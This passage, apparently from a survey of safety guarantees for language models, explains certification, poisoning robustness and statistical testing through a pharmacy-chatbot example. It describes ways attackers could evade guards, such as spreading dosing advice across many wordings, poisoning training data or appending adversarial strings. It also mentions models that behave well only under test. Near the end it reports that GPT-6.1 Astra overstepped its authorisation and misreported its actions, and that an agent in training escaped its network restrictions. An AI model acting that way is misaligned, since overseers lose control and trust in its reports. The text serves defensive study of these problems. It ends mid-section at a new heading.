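The proof takes two steps. On any one attempt, the software can return $y$ only if the model writes it, which happens with probability $p(y \mid x)$, and the test accepts it. Rearranging the test shows that acceptance requires

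$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$$

If $y$ fails the test, the chance of returning it on that attempt is zero. In either case the chance is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$.

There are up to $T$ attempts, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the limit is the same for an honest question and for an attack by someone who knows the whole system. The chatbot's model can be any size, and nobody has to analyse its weights. The developer has to compute $p(y \mid x)$ with the same settings the software uses to sample tokens, because the proof assumes that $p(y \mid x)$ is the actual probability of sampling that answer.

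For an answer of 20 tokens and a threshold of 3 bits per token, $2^{kN}$ is $2^{60}$. If the answer is a tax-fraud plan and the guide gives each token a probability of $2^{-10}$, then $G(y)$ is $2^{-200}$ and the bound is $T \cdot 2^{-140}$, or about $T \times 7 \times 10^{-43}$. If the answer is about storing insulin, the guide might give each token a probability of $2^{-4}$, which makes the bound $T \cdot 2^{-20}$, or about one in a million for each attempt.

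The one-in-a-million limit applies to one exact wording, so the chatbot can still give the same good advice if it varies its answer across a great many wordings. A chatbot that always takes the most probable token gives one wording with probability 1, and the software would reject this answer every time.

The test also changes what an attacker has to do. Emde and colleagues use the example "The cow drinks milk". A model is very likely to write this sentence when told to repeat it, fairly likely when asked what a cow drinks, and less likely when asked which animal drinks milk. If VALID rejects the sentence after the question about cows, it will also reject it after the instruction to repeat it, but it may accept it after the vaguer question. Most jailbreaks try to make a forbidden text as likely as possible, which leads VALID to reject it. The attacker instead has to make the text likely enough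 for the model to write, but not so likely that it exceeds a limit that depends on the guide, whose probabilities outsiders can't see.

The bound is weaker for short texts. In the example, each token of the tax-fraud plan lowers the bound by a factor of $2^7$, so the bound for a forbidden text of two tokens is $T \cdot 2^{-14}$, or about one in 16,000 for each attempt. This could be a problem for the pharmacy, where a harmful text can be as short as "Two daily".

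### One text at a time

The main weakness of the certificate is that it limits each forbidden text separately, while the pharmacy wants to know the chance of getting any of them. Let $F_N$ be the set of forbidden texts with $N$ tokens. Adding up the separate limits gives

$$P(y \in F_N \mid x) \le T \cdot 2^{kN} \sum_{y \in F_N} G(y)$$

For 20 tokens and $k = 3$, the factor in front of the sum is $T \cdot 2^{60}$, or about $T \cdot 10^{18}$. Even with a single attempt, the bound is below 1 only if the guide's total probability for all forbidden texts of that length is below about one in $10^{18}$. Above that, the bound does not rule out the chatbot producing forbidden text every time.

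Whether the total is small enough depends on how many forbidden texts there are. Each version of the tax-fraud plan had a bound of $T \cdot 2^{-140}$. If each of the 20 positions had 10 suitable tokens, there would be $10^{20}$ versions, and their combined bound would still be only about $T \times 7 \times 10^{-23}$. With 128 suitable tokens per position, there would be $2^{140}$ versions and the combined bound would be $T$, which guarantees nothing.

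Dosing advice is a harder case because it resembles permitted answers. Suppose the guide gives its tokens a probability of $2^{-6}$ each. The bound for one piece of advice is then $T \cdot 2^{-60}$, which looks extremely safe, but eight choices per position are now enough to bring the combined bound up to $T$. An attacker could exploit this by asking the chatbot to phrase its advice as unpredictably as possible. If the model spread its answers evenly over all these versions, each version would pass the test, and the chatbot would give dosing advice on every request without violating any atomic certificate.

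Emde and colleagues state that the sum is intractable because the number of texts grows exponentially with length. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that there are too many possible texts to compute the probability of harmful output exactly. The domain certificate avoids the sum, but the developer has to choose the sample of forbidden texts. Hatfield-Dodds's objection therefore applies here as well, since the proof is sound but its value depends on that sample.

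The proof is possible because the guide doesn't take the prompt as input, but this is also a disadvantage. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that may properly answer "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due. The same answer would pass if a user asked how often to shower. They suggest training the chatbot's model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, so that the guide's input would include the word "shower".

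They also warn that a small guide may fail to distinguish similar-looking sentences with opposite meanings. VALID can keep a chatbot off a subject but probably can't ensure that its statements about that subject are correct. The paper's diagram of a medical chatbot includes a sentence beginning "The recommended dose of Paracetamol is" as an example of permitted content. A pharmacy that wanted to forbid dosing advice would need a guide that could distinguish it from other medical content.

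### Three experiments

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects, each with its own guide.

| Permitted subject | Chatbot's model | Guide's parameters | Forbidden texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B | 33.7 million | Film reviews, Bible passages and other texts |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2B | 109.3 million | Newsgroup posts on other topics, plus the texts above |
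| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | General-knowledge questions and answers |

They began with existing texts and set the threshold so that the software wrongly rejected 10% of the permitted ones. For every subject, 95% of the forbidden texts then had a certificate below $10^{-10}$. Among the medical chatbot's forbidden texts, the median certificate was about 24 orders of magnitude lower than the probability that Llama-3-8B assigned to the text after an ordinary question. An adversarial prompt could have raised the unguarded model's probability, so the comparison probably understates the benefit.

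For the medical chatbot, a threshold of 5.35 separated the two groups best, rejecting 99% of the forbidden texts and 1% of the permitted ones. But this threshold also weakens the proved bound, because it raises the factor $2^{kN}$ from $2^{60}$ to $2^{107}$ for a 20-token answer.

Those figures describe most of the forbidden texts, but a domain certificate has to cover the worst one in the sample. To bring the bound for every forbidden text in the medical sample down to $10^{-5}$, the researchers had to accept a false rejection rate of 15%. A developer who can tolerate about one unwanted answer a year would want a bound closer to $10^{-9}$, which would mean more false rejections.

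Allowing up to five attempts instead of one roughly halved the false rejection rate at most thresholds, while the bound rose only fivefold. The extra attempts take time, though the guide adds little because it is much smaller than the chatbot's model.

The researchers tested whether a small model trained only on permitted text could write the answers itself, using an artificial task in which models had to sort or change strings of characters. The small model completed 60% to 67% of the sequences correctly, compared with 91% to 93% for the larger general model. A model used as a guide can thus generate answers poorly and still tell permitted text from forbidden text.

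Emde and colleagues tested how much the certificate reduces useful answers on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. They counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right option and the software accepted a written reference answer to the same question. The model scored 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% with a certificate of $10^{-5}$, and 47.7% with a certificate of $10^{-10}$.

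This test was favourable because the guide had learned medicine from PubMedQA. On medical questions from MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark, the score fell from 37.1% with $\varepsilon$ set to 1, which guarantees nothing, to 14.1% with $\varepsilon$ set to $10^{-10}$. The researchers found that many MMLU answers were less similar to the guide's training text, so the software rejected correct ones. They expect training the guide on similar questions to help. The pharmacy would have the same problem if it trained a guide on leaflets and its chatbot answered in everyday language.

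### Starting from a pretrained guide

A guide trained from scratch learns language from a small collection of texts, and many businesses have little text to train it on. *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISM, a method that keeps the acceptance test but replaces the guide with Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained model of about a billion parameters.

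A pretrained model knows a lot about forbidden subjects, so without further training it makes a very poor guide. When the researchers tried one, it did worse than chance at separating forbidden texts from medical ones. They therefore trained it on about 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 answers on other subjects. One version, which uses gradient ascent, minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{permitted}}\left[\log G(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{forbidden}}\left[\log G(y)\right]$$

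The first term is the usual imitation loss, and the second falls as the guide gives forbidden texts less probability. Another version turns the guide into a classifier that gives each answer a single score for fit with the permitted subject. The researchers also tried two objectives that keep the guide close to a reference model, including direct preference optimization, but these gave weaker certificates.

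On real conversations from two collections not used in training, the classifier separated medical from other answers almost perfectly. VALID's guide also separated them well, but its certificates were less useful. On one of the collections, it wrongly rejected more than half of the permitted answers at every setting where the bound was meaningful, while both new guides could keep false rejections below 20%.

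The PubMedQA results are harder to interpret. The table gives scores in per cent for both papers.

| Guide | No certificate | $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ | $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, reported by Emde and colleagues | 73.4 | 66.7 | 47.7 |
| VALID, retested by Zhang and colleagues | 72.5 | 31.8 | 0.4 |
| Pretrained guide, gradient ascent | 72.5 | 65.5 | 45.1 |
| Pretrained guide, classifier | 72.5 | 72.4 | 72.4 |

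Zhang and colleagues retested VALID with the guide that Emde and colleagues had published, but got far lower scores than the original paper and give no reason for the difference. The two teams may have certified different forbidden texts, and one difficult text is enough to force a stricter threshold. If so, how much certification lowers scores depends heavily on who compiles the list. The gradient-ascent guide clearly beats VALID in the retest but scores slightly lower than VALID did in the original paper.

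The classifier's result is remarkable because tightening the certificate by five orders of magnitude had no downside. The paper doesn't explain, however, how the classifier's score replaces $G(y)$ in the bound. The proof for a single text would work with any fixed positive score, because neither step requires the guide's values to add up to 1. But a bound on all forbidden texts together would be even harder to get, because a classifier's scores could add up to any amount, unlike a language model's probabilities, which can't total more than 1.

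Two further tests are closer to the pharmacy's problem. In the first, the researchers reversed the correct answers to PubMedQA questions and had a model write convincing explanations for the false ones. The classifier ranked the true answer above the false one about 92% of the time, and VALID's guide did so about 80% of the time. The pretrained model without further training scored 84%, so a knowledge of language helped more here than training on medical text alone.

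The second test used 100 mathematics problems written as medical stories, such as dosage calculations. Zhang and colleagues report that these easily tricked VALID, with an F1 score of 0.482. F1 combines the share of forbidden texts caught with the share of rejections that were justified. The score is low partly because the test had far more permitted answers than problems. VALID's guide still caught 86% of the problems, though it also rejected 17% of ordinary medical answers. The classifier caught all the problems with no false rejections.

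This is encouraging for a pharmacy that wants to separate dosing advice from other medical answers, because the pharmacy could train a guide on examples of both. But the classifier would still classify each answer without the question, and the certificate would still cover only the wordings on the pharmacy's list.

### Certificates against poisoned training data

A chatbot can also fail because someone tampered with its training data. If the pharmacy buys a collection of example conversations, a hostile supplier could slip in some that teach the model to recommend a particular dose. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) prove how many training examples an attacker would have to change to alter a given answer.

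They divide the training data into separate parts, called shards, and train one model on each. The models then vote on every token. The proof assumes the worst, that changing one example in a shard gives the attacker full control of that shard's vote. If the winning token has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up has $V_2$, no attacker who changes at most $r$ examples can alter the result as long as

$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2r + 1$$

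The factor of 2 comes from the fact that each captured vote can move from the leader to the runner-up. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of the pharmacy's answer, with 14 for "Ask", four for "Take" and two for "Please". The margin is 10, so four changed examples cannot alter the word. With five, "Ask" and "Take" could tie at nine.

A change of wording may be harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also ask how many changes it would take to produce a specific harmful token. Their algorithm follows the strategy that needs the fewest changes, which is to move votes from the leading tokens to the target. If no model voted for "Two", an attacker would need at least seven changes to tie it with "Ask". Up to six changes therefore could not make the chatbot produce "Two", though only up to four are guaranteed to leave its answer unchanged.

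Longer answers are harder because each token depends on those before it. The models have to agree on each token before voting on the next, and the certificate for a phrase is only as strong as its weakest token. Voting on whole phrases is faster, but it splits the votes among slightly different wordings and shrinks the margins.

In the largest experiment, the researchers split 50,000 examples of software agents calling tools into 500 shards and used them to train 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble issue a different valid tool call. The ensemble chose the correct tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before this training, but it took 150 seconds to answer on a single processor instead of 0.3. Training only the last three layers made answers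 up to 5.9 times faster, but lowered the median to 163 examples and accuracy to 54%.

Certificates for ordinary conversation were weaker. With 20 shards of preference data and models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, simple voting certified the first token against one changed example for 86% to 95% of prompts, and against nine changed examples for 10% to 46%. The certified opening averaged about six tokens against one changed example and half a token or less against nine.

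Ensemble voting worked better against practical attacks than the proof guarantees. When the researchers altered 10% of the preference data, far more than nine examples, attacks on a single model succeeded up to 48.9% of the time, while every attack on the ensemble succeeded less than 6% of the time.

These certificates cover tampering with the training data, not what a customer types. Ghitu and Wicker describe attacks through prompts as an open problem. The certificate also covers only changes from what the ensemble would have said without tampering, so if the untampered chatbot would recommend a dose, the certificate protects that recommendation too.

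### Proofs from a network's weights

The most direct proof would work from the network's weights, which are known and in principle determine the probability of every answer to every prompt. But with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, like Gemma 2's, there are about $10^{108}$ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so a proof has to deal with them in groups.

One way is to calculate a range for each number inside the network that covers every prompt in the group, layer by layer. The resulting ranges are sound but often far too wide. Suppose two internal values each lie between 0 and 1 and are always equal. Their difference is always 0, but a calculation that keeps only the two ranges puts it between −1 and 1. If the next layer multiplies the difference by 10, the range runs from −10 to 10. Language models use an exponential function to turn such scores into probabilities, so a range 20 wide becomes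 a factor of nearly 500 million. This error can grow through the many layers of a large model.

In 2025 Emde and colleagues knew of only vacuous certificates for a general language model without a guard, such as the statement that no text has a probability above 1. This was true even of the models in their own experiments, which had 2 to 8 billion parameters. Most research on proofs against adversarial inputs had dealt with models that classify text rather than generate it.

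Dalrymple and colleagues hope that a better understanding of a network's internal workings will lead to tighter bounds. VALID and the voting method could be applied to models of 1 to 8 billion parameters because they don't analyze those workings. VALID needs only the probability of the answer, and the voting method needs only each model's vote.

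## Statistical bounds from testing

The certificates for constraints on meaning limit the probability of particular wordings, but the pharmacy's manager wants to know how often the chatbot will give dosing advice in any wording. The engineer can get an average-case bound on that rate for ordinary customers by having a pharmacist judge the test answers. She doesn't need the model's weights or token probabilities, so she can test a model that another company runs. She can also test any rule, as long as a reader can judge whether an answer follows it.

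The result is a probability that holds only under certain conditions, which is probably the best guarantee most deployers can get for a rule like this. If at most one answer in 200 breaks the rule and the chatbot answers 1,000 questions a day, a manager should expect no more than about five bad answers a day, and can use that estimate to decide whether to pay a pharmacist to look for them.

### What a test without failures shows

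Suppose the chatbot breaks its rule with probability $p$ on a question drawn at random from some source. The probability that $n$ independent questions produce no failure is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, a clean test would be a rare piece of luck. The engineer therefore looks for the value of $p$ at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

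If a model answers n randomly drawn questions without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 541 clean answers, the limit is 0.55%, or about one answer in 180. A perfect score on IFEval's 541 prompts would not give the pharmacy this bound, because the prompts are not a random sample of its customers' questions.

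If the test finds no failures, asking for 99% confidence instead of 95% raises the limit only to about $4.6/n$. One failure raises the 95% limit to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to $6.3/n$. With a single failure among the 541 answers, the engineer's limit would be about 0.9%. She can't get back to 0.55% by fixing the chatbot and running the same questions again. She would have changed the chatbot in response to those questions, so they would no longer be a fair sample of the questions the new version will get.

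If the pharmacist overlooks one in ten failures of every kind, the limit rises from 0.55% to 0.61%. But if he never recognises "one with breakfast and another at bedtime" as dosing advice, the test can't detect that kind of failure, however many answers he reads.

### One failure a year

Ten requests a second come to about 315 million a year. Emde and colleagues describe a deployer who tolerates one failure in that time, a rate of roughly 3 in a billion, which they round to $10^{-9}$. By the formula above, the deployer needs about 945 million test answers without a failure. The earlier figure of 3.7 billion is higher for two reasons. It uses the rounded rate, which alone brings the number to 3 billion, and it uses a two-sided 95% interval, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit.

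The 945 million answers would take three years at ten a second. A pharmacist judging one a minute without a break would need about 1,800 years, so a model would have to judge them instead. If that model wrongly flagged one good answer in a million, a person would have to check about 945 false alarms.

Direct testing is practical for more modest claims. Limiting the failure rate to one in 1,000 

takes about 3,000 answers without a failure, which a small team could read. Researchers have found ways to get more from the same amount of testing when the rate is lower or when they are choosing between several models and settings.

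### Letting a test decide whether to accept a model

A developer who trains a model against a safety score can't use the same prompts to certify it, because training may have fitted the model to them. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues therefore hold some prompts back for certification in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025). They use human comparisons to train two scoring models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. They then train the language model to maximize reward while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a threshold $\tau$.

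Next, the trained model answers the $m$ prompts that the developer held back. Let $\bar g$ be the average cost of those answers minus the threshold, and $s$ the standard deviation of the costs. The software computes an upper limit on the true average,

$$U = \bar g + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution and $\delta$ is the risk of error that the developer accepts. If $U$ is zero or less, the developer gets the model. Otherwise the procedure returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the old one.

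Suppose the average cost is 0.1 below the threshold, with a standard deviation of 2, and $\delta$ is 10%. With 4,000 held-back prompts, $U$ is about −0.06 and the model passes. With 400, $U$ is about +0.03, and a model with the same average fails because there is too little evidence.

The procedure can return an unsafe model only if the true average is above zero while $U$ is zero or below. The true average then exceeds its upper limit $U$, which happens with probability at most $\delta$, however the developer trained the model. Using the t-distribution assumes that the sample average is approximately normal, which is reasonable for thousands of answers. If the costs are bounded, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit without that assumption.

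Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $\delta$ at 10%. Every candidate passed the test, and none was unsafe on a large separate dataset. For 30 runs without a failure, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, barely below the guaranteed limit of 10%. The runs also resampled their training data, so they may not be fully independent.

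Another experiment compared the method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method with no held-back test, at five thresholds. Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, while the new method met all five, though with only one run at each. The caution didn't seem to make the model less helpful. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 new prompts and rated the new method's answer more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

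As with HIPO, the guarantee covers only an average and relies on a model's scores, here the cost model's scores for harm. The cost model's training loss depends only on the difference between two answers' costs, so adding the same number to every cost would leave the loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't make zero the boundary between harmful and harmless answers, and a deployer would have to read answers to find a sensible threshold. The pharmacy could avoid both problems in the final test by having its pharmacist label each answer 1 if it gives dosing advice and 0 otherwise, so that the average is the failure rate.

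A developer who gets "No Solution Found" will want to adjust the training and try again. If ten unsafe candidates each have a 10% chance of passing an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. To keep the overall risk at 10%, the developer has to divide that 10% among the attempts in advance.

### Calibrating a guard

Conformal risk control applies similar reasoning to the settings of a finished system. The deployer holds back a calibration set, runs the whole system on it at a given setting, and uses the average loss to bound the average loss on future prompts. The bound holds regardless of how the system works inside, but it requires the calibration and future prompts to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

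*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses this to certify a system in which a guard checks the answer as the model writes it. At the end of each claim (roughly a sentence), the guard scores the text so far. If its score for "safe" doesn't exceed its scores for the unsafe categories by a set margin, the software deletes the claim and the model writes another. A larger margin makes the system stricter. When the model gets stuck, the software disturbs the model's stored internal values to produce more varied attempts.

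The loss for an answer is the probability that the guard assigns to its being unsafe. If the average over $N$ calibration prompts is $\hat R$, the upper limit at confidence $1-\delta$ is

$$\hat r = \min\left\{\, h^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N};\, \hat R\right),\;\; \Phi_{\text{bin}}^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\delta}{e};\, N, \hat R\right) \right\}$$

with

$$h(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

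The function $h$ measures how poorly a true rate $b$ would explain an observed rate $a$. The first term is the rate above $\hat R$ at which $h$ reaches $\ln(1/\delta)/N$, and any higher rate would make the calibration result too unlikely. The second term is the corresponding limit from the binomial distribution, the rate at which a count as low as the observed one would have a probability of only $\delta/e$, where $e$ is about 2.718. Both limits are valid, so the deployer can use the lower one.

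If the guard gives every calibration answer a loss of zero, the first term becomes $1-\delta^{1/N}$, which is the zero-failure bound again. With 500 answers and an average loss of 5%, the limit at 95% confidence is about 7.5%.

Kang and colleagues state in their theorem that the risk of an answer is at most $\hat r$ with probability $1-\delta$, but they prove this limit only for the average risk. Suppose the guard scores 8% of answers as certainly unsafe and the rest as certainly safe. The average risk would then be 8%, so a limit of 10% would be correct, even though the risk of each unsafe answer would be 100%.

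A second theorem lets the deployer test several settings. The deployer divides $\delta$ among them and certifies a setting only if it passes at its own share. If a total of 5% were split equally among ten settings, each would have to pass at 0.5%. Kang and colleagues tested this with a risk limit of 10% on two collections of harmful requests, with strings of odd symbols added to break the model's restrictions. The measured risk stayed below 10% at every setting they evaluated and fell as the margin grew. With caching, the system took less than five seconds per answer, while writing ten answers and keeping the safest took more than 40 seconds and gave a higher risk.

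In this research "unsafe" means whatever a guard model scores as unsafe. The guard was Llama Guard 3 in most experiments and ShieldGemma in others, and the guard that steered the writing also supplied the scores for the certificate. An answer that fools the guard therefore gets through and then counts as safe. For a guard that gives a plain verdict, the missing part is easy to write down:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le P(\text{guard objects}) + P(\text{unsafe and guard does not object})$$

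Calibration against the guard's verdicts limits only the first term, so limiting the second requires a more accurate reader than the guard. If the pharmacist read 600 randomly chosen answers that the guard had passed and found no dosing advice, the second term would be at most about 0.5% at 95% confidence. The sentence about breakfast and bedtime would then count as a failure if the pharmacist recognised it as dosing advice, even if the guard had passed it.

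### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A test of 1,000 answers with no failures can't distinguish a true failure rate of one in a million from one in a trillion. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied whether such rates could be estimated with far fewer samples than it takes to see a failure. They used three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings, for example of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, and the rare event was that the model ranked one particular token first. They measured the true rates, which lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, with about 4.3 billion samples for each model and type of input. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

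Importance sampling draws from an altered distribution $q$ in which failures are common, then corrects for the change:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\,\mathbf{1}\{z \text{ fails}\}\right]$$

Here $z$ is whatever is random, either a prompt or an answer, $p$ is its original distribution, and the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives a certain harmful answer with probability 0.0001, and an altered version gives it with probability 0.5. In 500 samples from the altered version, the answer appears about 250 times. Each occurrence is weighted by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the average over all 500 samples is about 0.0001, which matches the original chatbot's probability. In 500 samples from the original chatbot, the answer would probably not have appeared at all.

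Wu and Hilton's other approach can estimate the probability of a failure without finding one. It records the model's internal activations on 65,536 ordinary inputs, splits each set of activations into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This produces more than four billion artificial combinations, and the method counts how many would produce the rare token. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the recombination approach because searching for failures can be hopeless. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input with a given hash, but the probability of that hash would be easy to estimate.

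The methods can underestimate or overestimate the probability of a rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) retested them on the same models. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and so gave an estimate of zero, while recombining activations gave estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches a rare event in stages. For example, it can split a one-in-a-million chance into six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. Its estimates were the most accurate overall, but their accuracy varied more from token to token.

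The best method depended on how the scoring weighted overestimates and underestimates. When the weights were about equal, the staged method won on two models and tied on the third. When underestimates carried a heavy penalty, recombining activations won because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu also point out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates, which a deployer wouldn't know.

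These are also estimates that lack the stated confidence level of the zero-failure bound, and an estimate of zero may only mean that the search failed. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a single bad token would be easy to filter out and that the failures people worry about involve long outputs.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to complete answers. They make an unsafe copy of a model by adding a vector to its internal activations, have the copy answer a fixed request many times, and weight each answer by how likely the original model is to give it relative to the copy. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. But the unsafe copy has to fail in the same ways as the original.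 If it rarely writes the original's typical harmful answer, a limited sample will probably miss that answer and the estimate will be too low.

Angell and colleagues also showed how much a test can miss when it tries each prompt only once. They gave 313 harmful requests to several models with ordinary safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For OLMo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A judge model decided which answers were harmful, so part of the increase may be error. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, it would have about a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. Even so, a customer who can press "try again" probably faces a higher risk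 than a single-answer test would indicate.

### Forecasting from a small test

A deployer may also want to know how bad the worst of next year's prompts will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from a small test. They first measure the probability $p_i$ that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, even if that probability is tiny, and convert it to a score

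$$\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern. If $\psi_{(n)}$ is the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_{(n)} + b$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger $n$.

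For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst prompt in 10,000 would fail about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably have shown no failure.

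Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They mostly measured risk as the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The average error was still a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude).

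A smaller experiment used sampled answers, which are closer to what a user would see. In 75% of cases in that experiment, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test. The deployer with 315 million requests a year and a test of 1,000 prompts would need to forecast for a deployment 315,000 times the size of its test. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to deployments of that size, but simulating one to check the forecasts was too expensive.

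### When prompts or models change

All these methods need future prompts to resemble the tested ones. Let $\pi(x)$ be the share of prompt $x$ in the tested source and $q(x)$ the probability that the chatbot fails on it. The test limits the average $\sum_x \pi(x)\,q(x)$. If the future shares are $\pi'(x)$ and no prompt becomes more than $c$ times as common as before, then

$$\sum_x \pi'(x)\,q(x) \;\le\; c \sum_x \pi(x)\,q(x)$$

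The pharmacy can therefore tolerate a moderate change. If questions about children's medicines become three times as common during a flu outbreak, and no other type of question grows by more than that, a limit of 0.55% rises to about 1.7%.

An adversary can make $c$ arbitrarily large by sending prompts that customers rarely or never send. If the chatbot always fails on one customer prompt in 1,000, a random test of 541 prompts has a 58% chance of missing all of these failures. An attacker who finds one such prompt can use it every time. If attackers sent 1% of all messages and always succeeded, the overall failure rate could reach 1.5%, almost three times the limit from the test. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the source of prompts doesn't change, and that adversaries can weaken the guarantee. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the source.

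Kang and colleagues calibrated their bound on attacks, but they optimised the odd symbols in those attacks against the language model without its guard. The bound applies to attacks produced this way, and would need a new calibration to cover attackers who also try to deceive the guard.

A model could break the condition itself by recognising tests and behaving well only during them. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating how often the model does something catastrophic on prompts from a source broad enough to give every possible real prompt at least a tiny probability. The estimate would have to be accurate at extremely low rates, which current methods have achieved only in tiny models.

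An update changes $q$ instead of $\pi$. The new version's failure rate is at most the old version's rate plus the share of prompts on which only the new version fails. The engineer can't learn that share without testing the new version, so she might as well repeat the whole test. She would also need to repeat it if the pharmacy rewrote the system message, because Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can shift a failure probability by orders of magnitude.

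One partial remedy is to keep testing after release. Jones and colleagues propose applying their method to live traffic, where the prompts are current and the forecast can improve as evidence comes in. The pharmacy could likewise have its pharmacist read a random sample of each week's conversations.

### How developers use test results

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of internal safety tests. In some tests the model continued tasks without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, or described its actions inaccurately, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The original report, in *The Wall Street Journal*, did not identify these evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than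 Predecessor'*.

OpenAI used these tests much as Chittepu and colleagues use theirs, to decide whether to accept a model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting on its work. Outsiders can't derive a failure rate or a confidence level from that description. But a developer doesn't need a bound to hold a model back, because failures in a test are evidence of a problem. A claim that a model is safe needs much more, including the number of tests and the source of the prompts.

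The case also shows why a bound from testing one version should not be applied to a new one. Astra had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI will investigate what caused the decline and keep refining the underlying model.

In the same month, a different OpenAI model, an agent in training, was supposed to work offline but found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

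A deployer can present such evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The pharmacy could claim in its safety case that at most 0.55% of answers to ordinary customers give dosing advice, at 95% confidence. It would name the month from which the engineer drew the 541 questions and the pharmacist who judged the answers, and list the versions of the model, system message and guard. A change to any of these would require a new test. The argument about hostile customers would need its own evidence, such as the results of tests by paid attackers.

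## Arguments that no general guarantee is possible

The pharmacy's manager would most like a guarantee that the chatbot will never give dosing advice, in any wording, to any customer. None of the methods so far provides one. Some researchers use probability, the theory of computation, cryptography and learning theory to argue that no general guarantee of this kind is possible. Each argument depends on premises that a deployer should check before giving up on a particular rule.

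### Prompts that bring out rare behaviour

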